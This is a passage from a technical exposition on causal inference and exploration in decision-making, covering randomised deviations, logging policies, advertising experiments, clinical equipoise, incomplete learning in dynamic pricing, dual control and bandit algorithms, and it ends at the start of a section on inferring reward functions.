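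Better estimation somewhat reduces the loss needed for a given precision. The plain weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.0071 here, because the number of switched cases varies by chance. A doubly robust estimate whose model predicts 10% for everyone brings it back to 0.0067. A model that also splits the cases into halves with success rates of 2% and 18% only reduces it to 0.0065, because rare yes-or-no outcomes remain mostly unpredictable. The gain is larger for an outcome like spending, where a model that explained three quarters of the variance would roughly halve the standard error. Without the model, halving it would require four times the loss.

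Spreading the deviations over more decisions also makes the comparison more precise. A site could get its 2,000 observations of the alternative by splitting 4,000 decisions evenly between the two options, or by choosing the alternative in 2,000 of 100,000 decisions. It would lose 40 successes either way. The larger sample would estimate the usual option's success rate from 98,000 decisions instead of 2,000. This would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.0099 to 0.0068, which is about half the variance. The drawback is that 100,000 decisions take 25 times as long as 4,000.

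Often the decision-maker only wants to know which option is better. If the usual option's success rate is already well known, putting the gap $\Delta$ two standard errors from zero takes about $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ switched decisions and loses about $4\sigma^2/\Delta$ successes. With $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, a gap of 0.02 requires 900 switched decisions and loses 18 successes, while a gap of 0.002 requires 90,000 and loses 180. Finding a smaller mistake therefore loses more successes, even though correcting it gains less per decision. A site that expects to make another 50,000 such decisions can gain at most 100 successes from learning the sign of a gap of 0.002, so it shouldn't give up 180 to learn it.

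These figures are for the average over all cases. If the site estimated the gap separately for ten equally common kinds of customer, each estimate would use 200 switched decisions and have a standard error of 0.021, which is as large as the gap.

### Adding noise to a controlled system

A householder who cancels the weather with a heater has no list of options to switch between, but they can add a small random amount $u$ to the heating and write it down. The room's distance from its target is then $Y=bu+e$, where $b$ is the effect of a kilowatt and $e$ is the part of the weather nobody could forecast. Regressing the outcome on $u$ gives

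$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}=\frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}=b.$$

Unlike with accidental slips, the analyst doesn't need the householder's forecast, because the record contains $u$ itself.

Suppose a kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Each morning the householder tosses a coin and sets the heater a quarter of a kilowatt above or below the best setting. After 100 days, the slope has a standard error of 0.4, so the analyst can tell a working heater from a dead one. The room's typical distance from its target has risen from 1 degree to 1.12. Nudges of half that size would be harder to notice, but the householder would need 400 days of them for the same precision, and the total extra squared distance would be the same. In general, the squared standard error of the slope, divided by $b^2$ and multiplied by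 the total extra squared distance, equals $\mathrm{Var}(e)$. A given relative precision therefore again requires a fixed total of extra squared distance, and here that total is larger when the forecasts are worse.

The outcome has to respond to the random nudge $u$ before the chooser does. A device like Kennaway's, which reacts to the outcome within a hundredth of a second, would cancel the nudge along with the disturbance, so the outcome would barely move with $u$. Dividing the outcome's covariance with $u$ by the total action's covariance with $u$ still gives $b$ in principle, because the nudge is unrelated to the disturbance. But if control is almost perfect, both covariances are close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise. Measuring the outcome before the controller reacts, or briefly switching the controller off, works better.

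### Where to deviate

The number of successes lost to reach a given precision is proportional to the gap between the options' success rates, so deviations lose the least where the chooser is nearly indifferent. Two thousand deviations lose 40 successes where the gap is 0.02 and 4 where it is 0.002. But near-ties, like cut-offs, reveal little about cases in which one option is far ahead. The best cases to randomise are those where the chooser estimates a near-tie but is uncertain, because the expected loss is small and the true gap could be large. At the first clinic, those cases were type B.

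When the aim is to judge a particular new rule, the rule itself determines which deviations are useful. Douglas and colleagues work out the logging policy that gives the most precise inverse-propensity estimate of a target rule when outcomes are successes and failures. If $\mu_d(x)$ is the success rate of option $d$, the best probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_d(x)\sqrt{\mu_d(x)}.$$

Successes get extra weight because a failure adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the estimate's errors come mainly from successes with large weights. In the paper's example, two options have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target rule takes the better one only 10% of the time. The best logging policy takes it 25% of the time. That policy succeeds in 30% of cases, against 18% for the target rule, and needs about a quarter fewer observations than running the target rule and averaging the results. This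 gain in both precision and reward is consistent with a fixed loss per deviation, because the target rule here is worse than the policy that tests it. The paper shows that if the target always takes the same option in each context, as an optimal chooser's rule would, the best test is to run the target itself. Every deviation then loses the full gap in reward.

The formula also requires success rates that the experiment is supposed to discover. Douglas and colleagues prove that when neither the rewards nor the target rule is known, giving every option equal probability protects best against the worst case. Rough knowledge helps a great deal. In one simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, the target rule spread its choices over the best ten. Choosing among the ten that looked best on noisy estimates gave as accurate an answer from 1,000 observations as uniform choice did from 100,000. If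 the estimates are very noisy, though, a design that relies on them can do worse than running the target rule itself, so Douglas and colleagues advise pulling each estimate towards the average for its context.

When there are many options, some will have no data. Douglas and colleagues give a sufficient condition for including an option in a given context, which is roughly that at least one success is expected from it there. For an option with a success rate of 0.1 in a context with 1,000 decisions, that means choosing it with a probability of about 1%. Below that, leaving the option out and accepting the bias may give a smaller error. In a simulation with 100,000 items and 1,000 observations, where the target rule used the best 200 items, the most accurate simple design spread its choices equally over 181 items. More data reduce the noise but not the bias, and with 100,000 observations the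 best number rose to 249. A decision-maker who doesn't yet know which rules they will want to test should lean towards including more options.

### Randomising around the intended choice

Random assignment removes the chooser's hidden knowledge from the comparison, and sometimes that knowledge is what the analyst most needs. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, illustrates this with an imaginary casino. The odds on its two slot machines depend on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, and the four combinations are equally common. The casino has studied its customers and sets the odds so that they tend to choose the wrong machine.

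| Situation | Machine the player would choose | Win rate there | Win rate on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights on | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, lights off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, lights on | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Average | – | 15% | 45% |

Someone who watches the players sees both machines pay out 15% of the time. A state inspector who sends players to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. The machines look the same in both sets of data, and a standard learning algorithm that experiments with them never does better than choosing by coin toss. Yet a player who notices which machine they are about to use, and then uses the other one, wins 45% of the time without needing to know anything about the lights or the drink.

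To discover this, the inspector has to ask each player which machine they intend to use and then assign them a machine at random. Among players who intended to use machine 1, those assigned to it win 15% of the time, and those assigned to machine 2 win 45%. Bareinboim and colleagues call this intention-specific randomisation.

At the second clinic, where the doctors chose according to a stomach complaint they never recorded, the same design would lead to the opposite advice. An ordinary trial would find no difference between the drugs. If the doctors first wrote down which drug they would prescribe, the trial would show that each group does 30 points better on the drug the doctors chose for it, and the analyst would not need to know what the doctors asked their patients.

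With only two options, an ordinary randomised trial and a record of free choices are together enough to work out how people would do on the option they didn't choose. Half the casino's players choose machine 1 and win 15% of the time on it. When all players are assigned at random, those assigned to machine 1 win 30% of the time, so the half who prefer machine 2 must win 45% of the time on machine 1. This calculation assumes that the players in both sets of data are alike. With three or more options, there are too many unknowns, and the experimenter has to record which option each person intended to choose.

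A reviewer for the NIPS conference, which published the paper, objected that if a player's intention is observable, the problem is an ordinary one with intention as part of the context. The researchers largely agreed, and replied that their contribution was to separate the intended action from the executed one and to use easily collected records of free choices. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm won about 150 fewer times over 1,000 plays than the best play would have. The shortfall fell to 11 when the algorithm treated intention as context, and to about 1 when it also started from the record of free choices. Most of the improvement therefore came from recording the intention. The simulations used invented casinos, and real people might state a different intention once they know that a coin toss will decide what they do.

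Overriding a well-informed choice can greatly reduce the chance of success. Lee and Bareinboim's *Structural Causal Bandits* gives an example in which a hidden coin toss determines both the action and which action would succeed. The action always succeeds when left alone but succeeds only half the time when fixed at either value, so each override lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points. A trial comparing the two fixed values would show no difference between them. An experimenter who leaves most decisions alone and records what the decision-maker intended to do in the rest would see the loss quickly.

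### What randomising changed in advertising

Advertising has the most cases in which researchers could compare the result of a randomised experiment with the estimate they would have got from the record. Ad systems choose whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will respond, so people who see an ad would often have bought the product anyway.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of field experiments on the ads that eBay bought next to search results. The benchmark experiment randomised 210 whole media markets and compared how sales changed in each group. People who click on search ads tend to want to buy already, and the measured returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. People who search for a company by name have usually already decided to visit its site, and ads on searches for eBay's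 own brand had no measurable short-term benefit.

Facebook's experiments randomise individual users. When the ad being tested wins the automatic auction for a slot on a control user's screen, the system shows the runner-up instead, so the control group sees what it would have seen without the campaign. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, analysed 15 such experiments from 2015, covering 500 million user observations. They measured the true effect with the control group. Then they ignored the control group and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing test-group users who had seen the ad with those who had not, as an advertiser without an experiment would.

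An experiment on one retailer's campaign, involving 25.5 million users, found that the ad raised purchases by 73% among people who saw it, with a 95% interval from 49% to 103%. Simply comparing people who had and hadn't seen the ad gave an estimate of 316%, and matching them on age and gender gave 222%. With the richest set of user data, five more elaborate methods gave estimates between 37% and 100%. One of these was within a percentage point of the experiment's estimate, but an advertiser without the experiment could not have known which one to believe.

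The estimates were further off in other campaigns. In one, the true effect was 2.4%, and the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. In another, the true effect was also 2.4%, but sorting users into groups with similar propensities gave estimates between −9% and −13%, so the bias can go in either direction. For purchases, every method was wrong by a factor of three in half of the experiments. Yet the matching had passed its checks, because matched users who had and hadn't seen the ads looked almost identical on the recorded variables. Gordon and colleagues calculated how much a missing variable would have to explain to close the gap, and in some campaigns it was more than all the recorded variables explained together.

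Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better data and newer methods could make up for the lack of randomisation. They used 663 experiments from November 2019 to March 2020, with more than 5,000 features per user. The median experiment had 7.3 million users and ran for 30 days. One method grouped users by their estimated propensity to see the ad. The other, double machine learning, combined a model of who saw the ad with a model of who responded, much as the doubly robust estimate does. The table shows the median increase in each outcome.

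| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning does better, but its median for purchases is still almost five times the experiments' median. Combining two models protects against an error in one of them but doesn't help when both leave out the same hidden cause.

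*Close Enough?* attributes the problem more to the data than to the models. A series of auctions, each with its own bids and predictions, determines whether a person sees an ad, and platforms typically don't store those details for later analysis. Some of the variation in who sees an ad is as good as random, because it depends on what unrelated advertisers happened to bid. But nobody recorded the probabilities, and according to the paper there is probably no business case for recording them across billions of auctions a day. Keeping a random control group is much cheaper than recording those probabilities.

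Advertisers chose to run these experiments, so the medians may not hold for others. The journal version of *Close Enough?* discloses that two of its authors were part-time Facebook employees, which gave them access to the data, and that the third works for Facebook's parent company and owns its stock. The results are hardly flattering to Facebook as an advertising company, but they do favour the experiments it offers its customers.

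Random assignment removes bias but not noise. In 6 of the 14 advertising campaigns from 2015 that measured purchases, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, even though each campaign had millions of users. The confidence interval for one campaign's effect ran from −21% to 23%. Purchases are rare and ads change them little, so even a very large experiment may be too small to show whether a campaign pays for itself.

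### Limits on deliberate deviation

An advertiser loses a few sales by experimenting. At the clinic, if World P is the true one, as the doctors believe, switching a type A patient lowers their chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. Medical ethics generally permits a randomised trial only under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The expected gap between the treatments must be about zero at the start, so that no patient expects to lose by taking part.

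Read strictly, this rules out randomising in exactly the cases where an optimal chooser's record is empty. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the expert community's uncertainty matters, rather than the individual doctor's. He called this clinical equipoise. On his view, the clinic may run its trial if other competent doctors prefer drug 2 for patients like these, however sure its own doctors are. If nobody prefers it, the clinic has to rely on bounds, accidental variation or outside evidence. Equipoise can also end during a trial. Once 10 of 20 switched patients have recovered, the case for switching the next ten is much weaker.

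Businesses more often set a limit on the total loss. Conservative bandit rules let a decision-maker explore only while the total reward stays above a fixed share of what a trusted baseline would have earned. Douglas and colleagues describe 2022 work by Wan and others that requires the logging policy to keep its average reward at or above a set share of the baseline's.

Suppose a site with a 12% success rate will accept a loss of at most 1% of its successes, or 0.0012 per decision. If the alternative might fail every time, the site can switch only 1% of decisions. Out of 100,000 decisions, that gives 1,000 observations of the alternative, with a standard error of 0.0095 if its success rate turns out to be 10%. If earlier evidence shows that the gap is no more than 0.02, the site can switch 6%, and the standard error falls to 0.0039. Bounds from the existing record can therefore allow a larger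 experiment, even when they are too wide to replace it. If the limit applies after every decision and not just at the end, a site with no information about the alternative can't try it before the 100th decision, when 1% of its expected successes first reaches 0.12, the most it could expect to lose by switching once.

A limit on the total loss does not determine how that loss is shared. Losing one per cent of all successes may matter little to a shop, but a clinic within the same limit could still violate equipoise by giving a particular patient a drug that every doctor knows to be worse.

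## Learning while acting: when the best current guess stops producing information

So far, the decision-maker has had a settled view of the options, right or wrong, but many decision-makers start without one and learn as they act. A new shop, for example, estimates from its past sales how demand depends on price, charges the price that looks best, and updates the estimate as more sales come in. The shop can stop learning while its estimate is still wrong, because a wrong estimate may correctly predict sales at the price that looks best.

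### A price that confirms a mistake

Suppose a shop sells an average of $10-p$ kilos of coffee a day at a price of $p$ dollars, and has no costs. The owner doesn't know how sales depend on price. They charge 3 dollars one day and 5 the next, and by chance sell 7.5 and 4.5 kilos instead of the average 7 and 5. The straight line through these two results is $12-1.5p$. If that line were right, the best price would be 4 dollars, and the shop would sell 6 kilos a day. The owner charges 4, and sales do average 6, because the true line and the estimated one cross there. The shop keeps earning an average of 24 dollars a day, although it would earn 25 at a price of 5.

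More data at the same price can't reveal the error. In a least-squares regression of sales on price, the variance of the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of daily sales around the true line and $\bar p$ is the average price. The first two days add 1 each to the sum, and a day at 4 dollars adds nothing. After ten years, the owner knows demand at 4 dollars very precisely but knows the slope no better than on the second day. Chance variation in sales would move the estimated best price around a little, but these movements shrink as the data accumulate.

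The loss can be much larger than a dollar. An owner who believed that demand was $4-0.25p$ would charge 8 dollars, sell the 2 kilos they expected, and earn 16 dollars a day. For every price between 0 and 10 dollars, there is some straight-line belief about demand that would lead the owner to charge that price and sell the amount they expected.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call this incomplete learning. In 1974, Michael Rothschild showed that a seller choosing from a finite list of prices may never find the best one, even if the seller plans ahead and experiments whenever it is worth the cost. A run of bad luck can make the best price look so poor that another trial isn't worth the cost. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) describes the general pattern. A seller who maximises discounted revenue, given their beliefs about separate options,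 tries some of them a limited number of times and then settles on one, which may not be the best.

Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same thing can happen when the seller can charge any price in a range and knows that one of two demand lines is true. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller in this position who thinks only about the next customer. In one example, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under the first line and $0.8-0.3p$ under the second. The best price is 0.78 if the first line is true and 1.33 if the second is. An unsure seller charges a price in between, which is exactly 1 if they give the second line a probability of two thirds. At that price, the chance of a sale is 50% under both lines, so no customer's decision will change the seller's mind. The seller loses 8% of the best possible revenue if the first line is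 true and 6% if the second is.

A price like this is called uninformative. If there is only one such price, the short-sighted seller's prices converge either to it or to the true best price, each with positive probability. Harrison and colleagues propose that the seller avoid any price at which the two predictions differ by less than some fixed amount. The seller's beliefs then approach the truth exponentially fast, and the total loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers arrive.

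McLennan and a co-author later proved that if a short-sighted decision-maker can fall into such a trap, so can one who plans optimally but discounts the future heavily. Getting stuck therefore doesn't prove that the decision-maker made a mistake. Even an ideal learner's settled choice shows only that the option looked best when they stopped experimenting, so the optimal-choice bounds may not hold.

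### What it costs to keep learning

To see how much revenue a seller must give up to avoid the trap, suppose the coffee shop already charges the best price, 5 dollars, and the owner knows that it sells 5 kilos a day at that price but not how sales would change at other prices. Revenue is $p(10-p)=25-(p-5)^2$, so a day priced $\delta$ dollars away from 5 loses $\delta^2$ dollars and adds $\delta^2$ to the sum that determines the precision of the slope estimate. That precision therefore depends only on the total loss, as it did with the random nudges to the heater. After experiments that lose $L$ dollars in total, the slope estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/L$.

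An error in the slope leads to an error about 2.5 times as large in the price, which costs an average of $6.25\sigma^2/L$ dollars on each later day. Over $T$ days, the total loss is roughly

$$L+\frac{6.25\,\sigma^2\,T}{L}.$$

The total loss is smallest, at $5\sigma\sqrt T$, when $L=2.5\sigma\sqrt T$. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 days, the owner should spend about 250 dollars on experiments and will lose about 500 dollars in all, out of a possible 250,000.

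*Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) explains that when a price that reveals nothing new about demand may also be the best one, a seller can learn quickly only by moving away from it, and loses revenue if it was the best price. In the worst case, the loss under any pricing policy grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of sales periods. This is only a sketch of the argument.

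Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, prove the same $\sqrt T$ rate for straight-line demand and give policies that achieve it. They also consider a seller who already knows average demand at one incumbent price, such as a bank that has charged the same interest rate for years. The smallest achievable loss for this seller grows only like $\log T$, provided the best price is some distance from the incumbent one. When the number of customers rises from 10,000 to a million, $\sqrt T$ becomes ten times as large, while $\log T$ grows by half. The coffee shop's owner knew demand at 5 dollars but still faced a loss of order $\sqrt T$, because 5 dollars was also the best price.

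The usual remedies change the short-sighted rule only slightly. Broder and Rusmevichientong divide time into cycles of increasing length and begin each with a few fixed experimental prices. Den Boer and Zwart instead keep prices out of a "taboo interval" around the uninformative ones. According to a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report cited by Keskin and Zeevi, short-sighted pricing was common in many industries, and pricing executives usually did not experiment.

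### Dual control

Engineers met the problem earlier, when A. A. Feldbaum described in 1960 and 1961 a controller that must both steer a system and learn how it responds. He called this dual control. He showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance between steering and learning, if the description of the system's state includes the controller's current beliefs. Each action then affects both immediate performance and the beliefs that guide later actions.

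The calculation quickly becomes impractical. In Morozov's *Learning and Active Control of Stationary Autoregression with Unknown Slope and Persistence*, a system with one outcome, one control and two unknown numbers requires a six-dimensional state. The paper, a preliminary draft, finds that the best rule experiments substantially and sometimes jumps from one action to a very different one. Experimentation isn't always so valuable. Morozov describes a 1972 study by Edward Prescott of a simpler system, with one unknown slope and up to six periods, in which a short-sighted rule did almost as well as the best one unless the initial uncertainty was very large.

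A policymaker can control an outcome well while having very poor estimates of how the controls affect it. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, simulated a policymaker with two controls whose true effects on the outcome were 1 and 2 per unit. The policymaker repeatedly chose the combination that looked best for hitting a target in the next period, then updated the estimates. Taylor compared this with a rule that alternates between the controls, using one at a time. The table shows the results after 3,000 periods, averaged over 100 runs.

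| | One-period optimal rule | Alternating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimated first effect | 3.76 | 0.0007 |
| Variance of the estimated second effect | 7.42 | 0.0025 |
| Average squared miss, beyond unavoidable noise | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |

Under the one-period rule, the variance of the first estimate had been 3.97 after ten periods, so the policymaker learned almost nothing more about it from the next 2,990. The policymaker could still hit the target, because that only requires knowing what the usual mixture of controls does, and using them in nearly the same proportions each period reveals this. The separate effects of the controls would matter if the target changed or one control became unavailable. Learning them increased the miss by only 0.0002, which is tiny compared with the unavoidable noise variance of 1.

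Control engineers express the requirement as persistent excitation. Let $x_t$ be the list of control settings in period $t$. The condition is that for some window length $m$ and some $\alpha>0$, every window satisfies

$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+m} x_s x_s^{\top}\succeq \alpha I,$$

which means that the settings keep varying in every direction, including combinations of controls. Taylor's figures show how the one-period rule fails this test. The information about the best-measured combination rose from 17 to 788 between periods 10 and 3,000, while the information about the worst-measured one went from 0.067 to 0.068. Under the alternating rule, the second figure reached 388.

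### Three algorithms that keep exploring

Epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest way to keep learning. With probability $\varepsilon$ the algorithm picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the option with the best average so far. If two options succeed 50% and 60% of the time and $\varepsilon$ stays at 10%, the algorithm will on average pick the worse one at least 5,000 times in 100,000 decisions and get at least 500 fewer successes than it would by always picking the better one. Most versions therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ over time.

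Upper confidence bounds direct the exploration towards options with few trials. For each option $a$, the algorithm takes the average result $\hat\mu_a$ and adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of trials $n_a$. In a common version for outcomes between 0 and 1, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $t$ is the number of decisions so far. Suppose that after 1,000 decisions, one option has succeeded in 60% of 900 trials and the other in 50% of 100. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.87, so the algorithm tries the second option again. Either that option turns out to be good, or its bonus shrinks until the algorithm leaves it alone.

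Wang, Talluri and Li (2021), in *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates*, apply the same idea to prices. Their algorithm finds every demand curve that is reasonably compatible with the data, selects the one with the highest predicted revenue, and charges that curve's best price. Suppose the coffee shop's data are compatible with any line that predicts sales of 6 kilos at 4 dollars and falls by between 0.75 and 2.25 kilos per dollar. The line with the highest predicted revenue is $9-0.75p$, which predicts 27 dollars a day at a price of 6. The shop charges 6 and sells 4 kilos instead of the predicted 4.5, which rules out some of the flatter lines. The algorithm wouldn't stay at 4 dollars while the slope was uncertain, because every line through that point, except the one that falls by 1.5 kilos per dollar, has a different best price and predicts more than 24 dollars there.

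Thompson sampling explores through randomness rather than optimism. The algorithm keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, draws one state at random from these probabilities, and takes the action that would be best in that state. It then updates the probabilities based on the result and draws again. In Harrison and colleagues' example, a seller who gives the second line a probability of two thirds would charge 1.33 with probability two thirds and 0.78 otherwise, but never the uninformative compromise of 1. As evidence accumulates, the algorithm draws the wrong line less often, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

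### The least exploration that will do

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found a lower limit on how often any good algorithm must try an inferior option. Let the best option succeed with probability $\mu^*$ and another with probability $\mu$. If $N(T)$ is the number of times the algorithm tries the other option in $T$ decisions, then

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{E[N(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu^*}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu^*}}.$$

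The denominator, $d$, measures how much evidence one trial of the inferior option gives, on average, against the possibility that it is as good as the best. After $n$ trials, the chance of having been misled is roughly $e^{-nd}$. An algorithm that wrongly gives up on an option may lose something on every remaining decision, so it must reduce this chance to about $1/T$, which takes about $(\ln T)/d$ trials.

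For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the denominator is 0.0204. Since $\ln 100{,}000$ is 11.5, the formula gives about 564 trials of the worse option in 100,000 decisions, which would lose about 56 successes. The limit is exact only as $T$ grows without bound, so 564 is only a guide. The limit applies to algorithms whose losses grow slowly whatever the true success rates are. Someone who stuck to one option and happened to pick the better one would need no trials of the other, but would do very badly if the rates were reversed.

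The limit also assumes that trials of one option give no information about the others. Tehrani and colleagues assumed instead that the true demand curve was one of a few known curves. A sale at any candidate price then gave information about all the candidate prices, and the total loss stayed bounded instead of growing with $\ln T$.

### What a learner leaves in the log

This log would contain 99,436 trials of the better option and 564 of the worse one. The standard error of the success rate is 0.2 percentage points for the better option and 2.1 for the worse one. Clearly bad options leave even less evidence, because a learner needs fewer trials to reject them. The limit is only 21 trials for an option that succeeds 10% of the time when the best option succeeds 60% of the time.

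The trials are also concentrated at the beginning. If the algorithm kept to the limit throughout, about 338 of the 564 trials would fall in the first 1,000 decisions and only 113 in the last 90,000. If customers or patients have changed since then, the log contains little recent evidence about the rejected option. The order in which a learner tried and dropped the options may still be evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

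Ordinary averages and confidence intervals can be wrong on such data, even when every trial is recorded correctly. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a learner tries it once, then tries it once more only if it succeeds. Half of such learners record an average of 0%, a quarter record 50%, and a quarter record 100%, so the expected average is 37.5% rather than 50%. The average is too low because learners try again only after a success, so the second trial can lower a high average but never raise a low one. The usual 95% interval is calculated as if results did not influence the number of trials, so it may contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

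Propensity weights can remove this bias if the log includes the probability of each choice at the time it was made. Epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling both supply these probabilities. Upper confidence bounds do not supply usable ones, because past results determine the next choice (apart from ties), so every propensity is 0 or 1. Even with Thompson sampling, the weights can become very large. In a log that follows the Lai–Robbins limit, the worse option's propensity falls to about 1 in 2,000 by the end, so one late success is counted about 2,000 times.

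An analyst can instead use wider intervals, which don't require propensities. The confidence set in Wang and colleagues' algorithm has a chosen probability of containing the true demand curve in all periods at once, even though the algorithm sets each price based on earlier sales. The same kind of formula for a single success rate gives a 95% interval of about ±7.4 percentage points after 564 trials, compared with ±4.1 from the ordinary formula. The wider interval remains valid however often the analyst checks the results and whenever they stop.

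### When the best current guess is enough

Deliberate exploration is unnecessary if the choices that look best also produce the missing information. The simplest case is a seller who already knows how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose the coffee shop's owner knows that each extra dollar loses one kilo of sales, but wrongly believes that demand is $12-p$. They charge 6 dollars and expect to sell 6 kilos. They sell 4 on average, work out that demand must be $10-p$, and change the price to 5. Any price would have revealed the error, because demand lines with the same slope never cross and so predict different sales at every price.

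Wang and colleagues' summary of earlier work lists several policies whose losses grow like $\log T$ when the price coefficient is known, while comparable policies for an unknown coefficient lose about $\sqrt T$. These results are for particular policies and don't prove that the best current guess is always enough. The coefficient the owner assumes also has to be correct. An owner who is wrongly certain that each one-dollar price increase reduces sales by 1.5 kilos, and updates only the estimated level of demand, ends up at a price of 4 dollars and stays there.

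In control theory, *The identification and control of unknown linear discrete systems* (Schwartz and Steiglitz, 1971) considers a similar case, in which the effect of the control is known but the persistence of past outcomes is not. If the remaining uncertainty depends only on the number of observations and not on the actions, the controller can estimate first and then act as if the estimate were true, with no loss over any number of periods.

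Varied contexts can help when the options are separate treatments. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi proved in 2021 that a learner choosing between two options does not need to explore if outcomes are linear in the context and the contexts are diverse enough. Roughly, the patients assigned to drug 2 under any current estimates must differ from one another in every measured respect, so that their results show how each measurement affects the drug's outcome. The loss then grows only like $\log T$. The researchers also propose following the best current guess at first, checking whether the data are varied enough, and exploring only if they are not.

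Much of this depends on the linear formula, which lets the learner predict drug 2's effect on patients who never receive it. An analyst of the first clinic could do that only by assuming that the drug's advantage was the same for types A and B. Varied contexts do not solve the pricing problem either. If the coffee shop always charges more at weekends because demand is higher, the owner can't separate the effect of the price from that of the weekend. This is the same collinearity that hid the effect of the heater. In Wang and colleagues' summary, policies lose about $\sqrt T$ when the price coefficient is unknown, even if each customer's characteristics are drawn independently.

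It helps a seller when something changes the best price without changing the demand curve. Suppose the coffee shop's owner, still believing that demand is $12-1.5p$, has only 3 kilos left to sell today. They raise the price to 6 dollars, expecting to sell exactly 3, but customers want 4, so the owner discovers the error. Den Boer and Zwart showed in 2015 that a seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons can learn by following a slightly modified version of the short-sighted rule, because the best price keeps changing with the remaining stock.

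Keskin and Zeevi (2017) prove in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* that when a decision-maker always acts on the latest estimate, the estimate may get stuck at a wrong value, but this may be avoided if the true value drifts away from that wrong value at a suitable rate. Forgetting old data at the right pace can also improve the estimates without forced exploration.

All these results need a model that relates demand at one price to demand at another. In *A Primal-dual Learning Algorithm for Personalized Dynamic Pricing with an Inventory Constraint*, Chen and Gallego (2018) assume only that demand changes smoothly with price. They remark that exploring a wider range of prices then seems necessary, because trying prices near the current one reveals nothing about distant ones.

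### A florist that stopped advertising

The seller's own decisions can also remove helpful variation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates an online florist with 15 bouquets to sell in each season of 20 periods. In every period, the florist sets a discount on a bouquet bought with a vase and bids for a search advertisement. If the florist bids zero, the shop still sells to customers who arrive without the advertisement, but it learns nothing about how bids affect clicks.

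When the florist began with no strong opinion and demand was high, acting on the best current estimate earned only 11 dollars less over 500 seasons than a florist who knew everything would have earned. Thompson sampling earned 25 dollars less, and epsilon-greedy choice 722 dollars less. The best bid switched on and off as the remaining stock changed, so the florist kept learning about clicks without trying to.

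Mohammadi then gave the florist a 98% prior belief that customers barely respond to bids, although advertising was profitable in that market. The florist who acted on the average of these beliefs never placed a bid in any of 200 runs of 1,000 seasons, so no evidence ever contradicted the decision not to advertise. This florist lost 465 dollars a season out of a possible 826.

Florists using Thompson sampling eventually started bidding, but how soon depended on how often they drew a new belief. Each draw had a 2% chance of being a market in which bidding pays. On average, a florist who drew once a season first bid in season 51, and one who drew in every period, 20 times a season, first bid in season 3. Their total losses were about $23,200 and $2,000, respectively. If the prior had given responsive customers a probability of zero, neither would ever have bid.

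The study used no retailer's records, and the florist knew the correct form of the demand model, so the exact losses are weak evidence about real shops. Mohammadi also tested one way the model could be wrong, by letting patient customers wait when the discount fell below its recent level. The florist recorded these customers as not wanting the flowers. In a weak market with very patient customers, the florist assigned a probability of only about 0.3 to the true state of demand after 300 seasons, compared with nearly 1 when customers were impatient. Holding the discount constant within each season stopped the waiting, and the florist could still learn by changing it between seasons.

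## What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward function

So far, the analyst has mostly known what the decision-maker wanted and tried to work out what the options do. Economists who study shoppers, and engineers who want a machine to drive like an expert, often know instead what each action leads to, but not how much the person values the results.

Suppose a canteen sells soup, salad and pasta at the same price, and one customer has soup every working day for a year. If the customer always chooses the best option, soup is worth at least as much to them as either alternative. Every reward function that ranks soup top fits this record, whether the customer loves soup or prefers it only slightly, and whether salad or pasta comes second. Assigning the three values at random would put soup top a third of the time, so the first lunch rules out two thirds of such guesses, and the rest of the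 year's lunches rule out no more.

### Choices that affect later choices

Many decisions change the situation in which the next one is made. The usual model for these is a Markov decision process. At each step, the demonstrator's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The demonstrator maximises the expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

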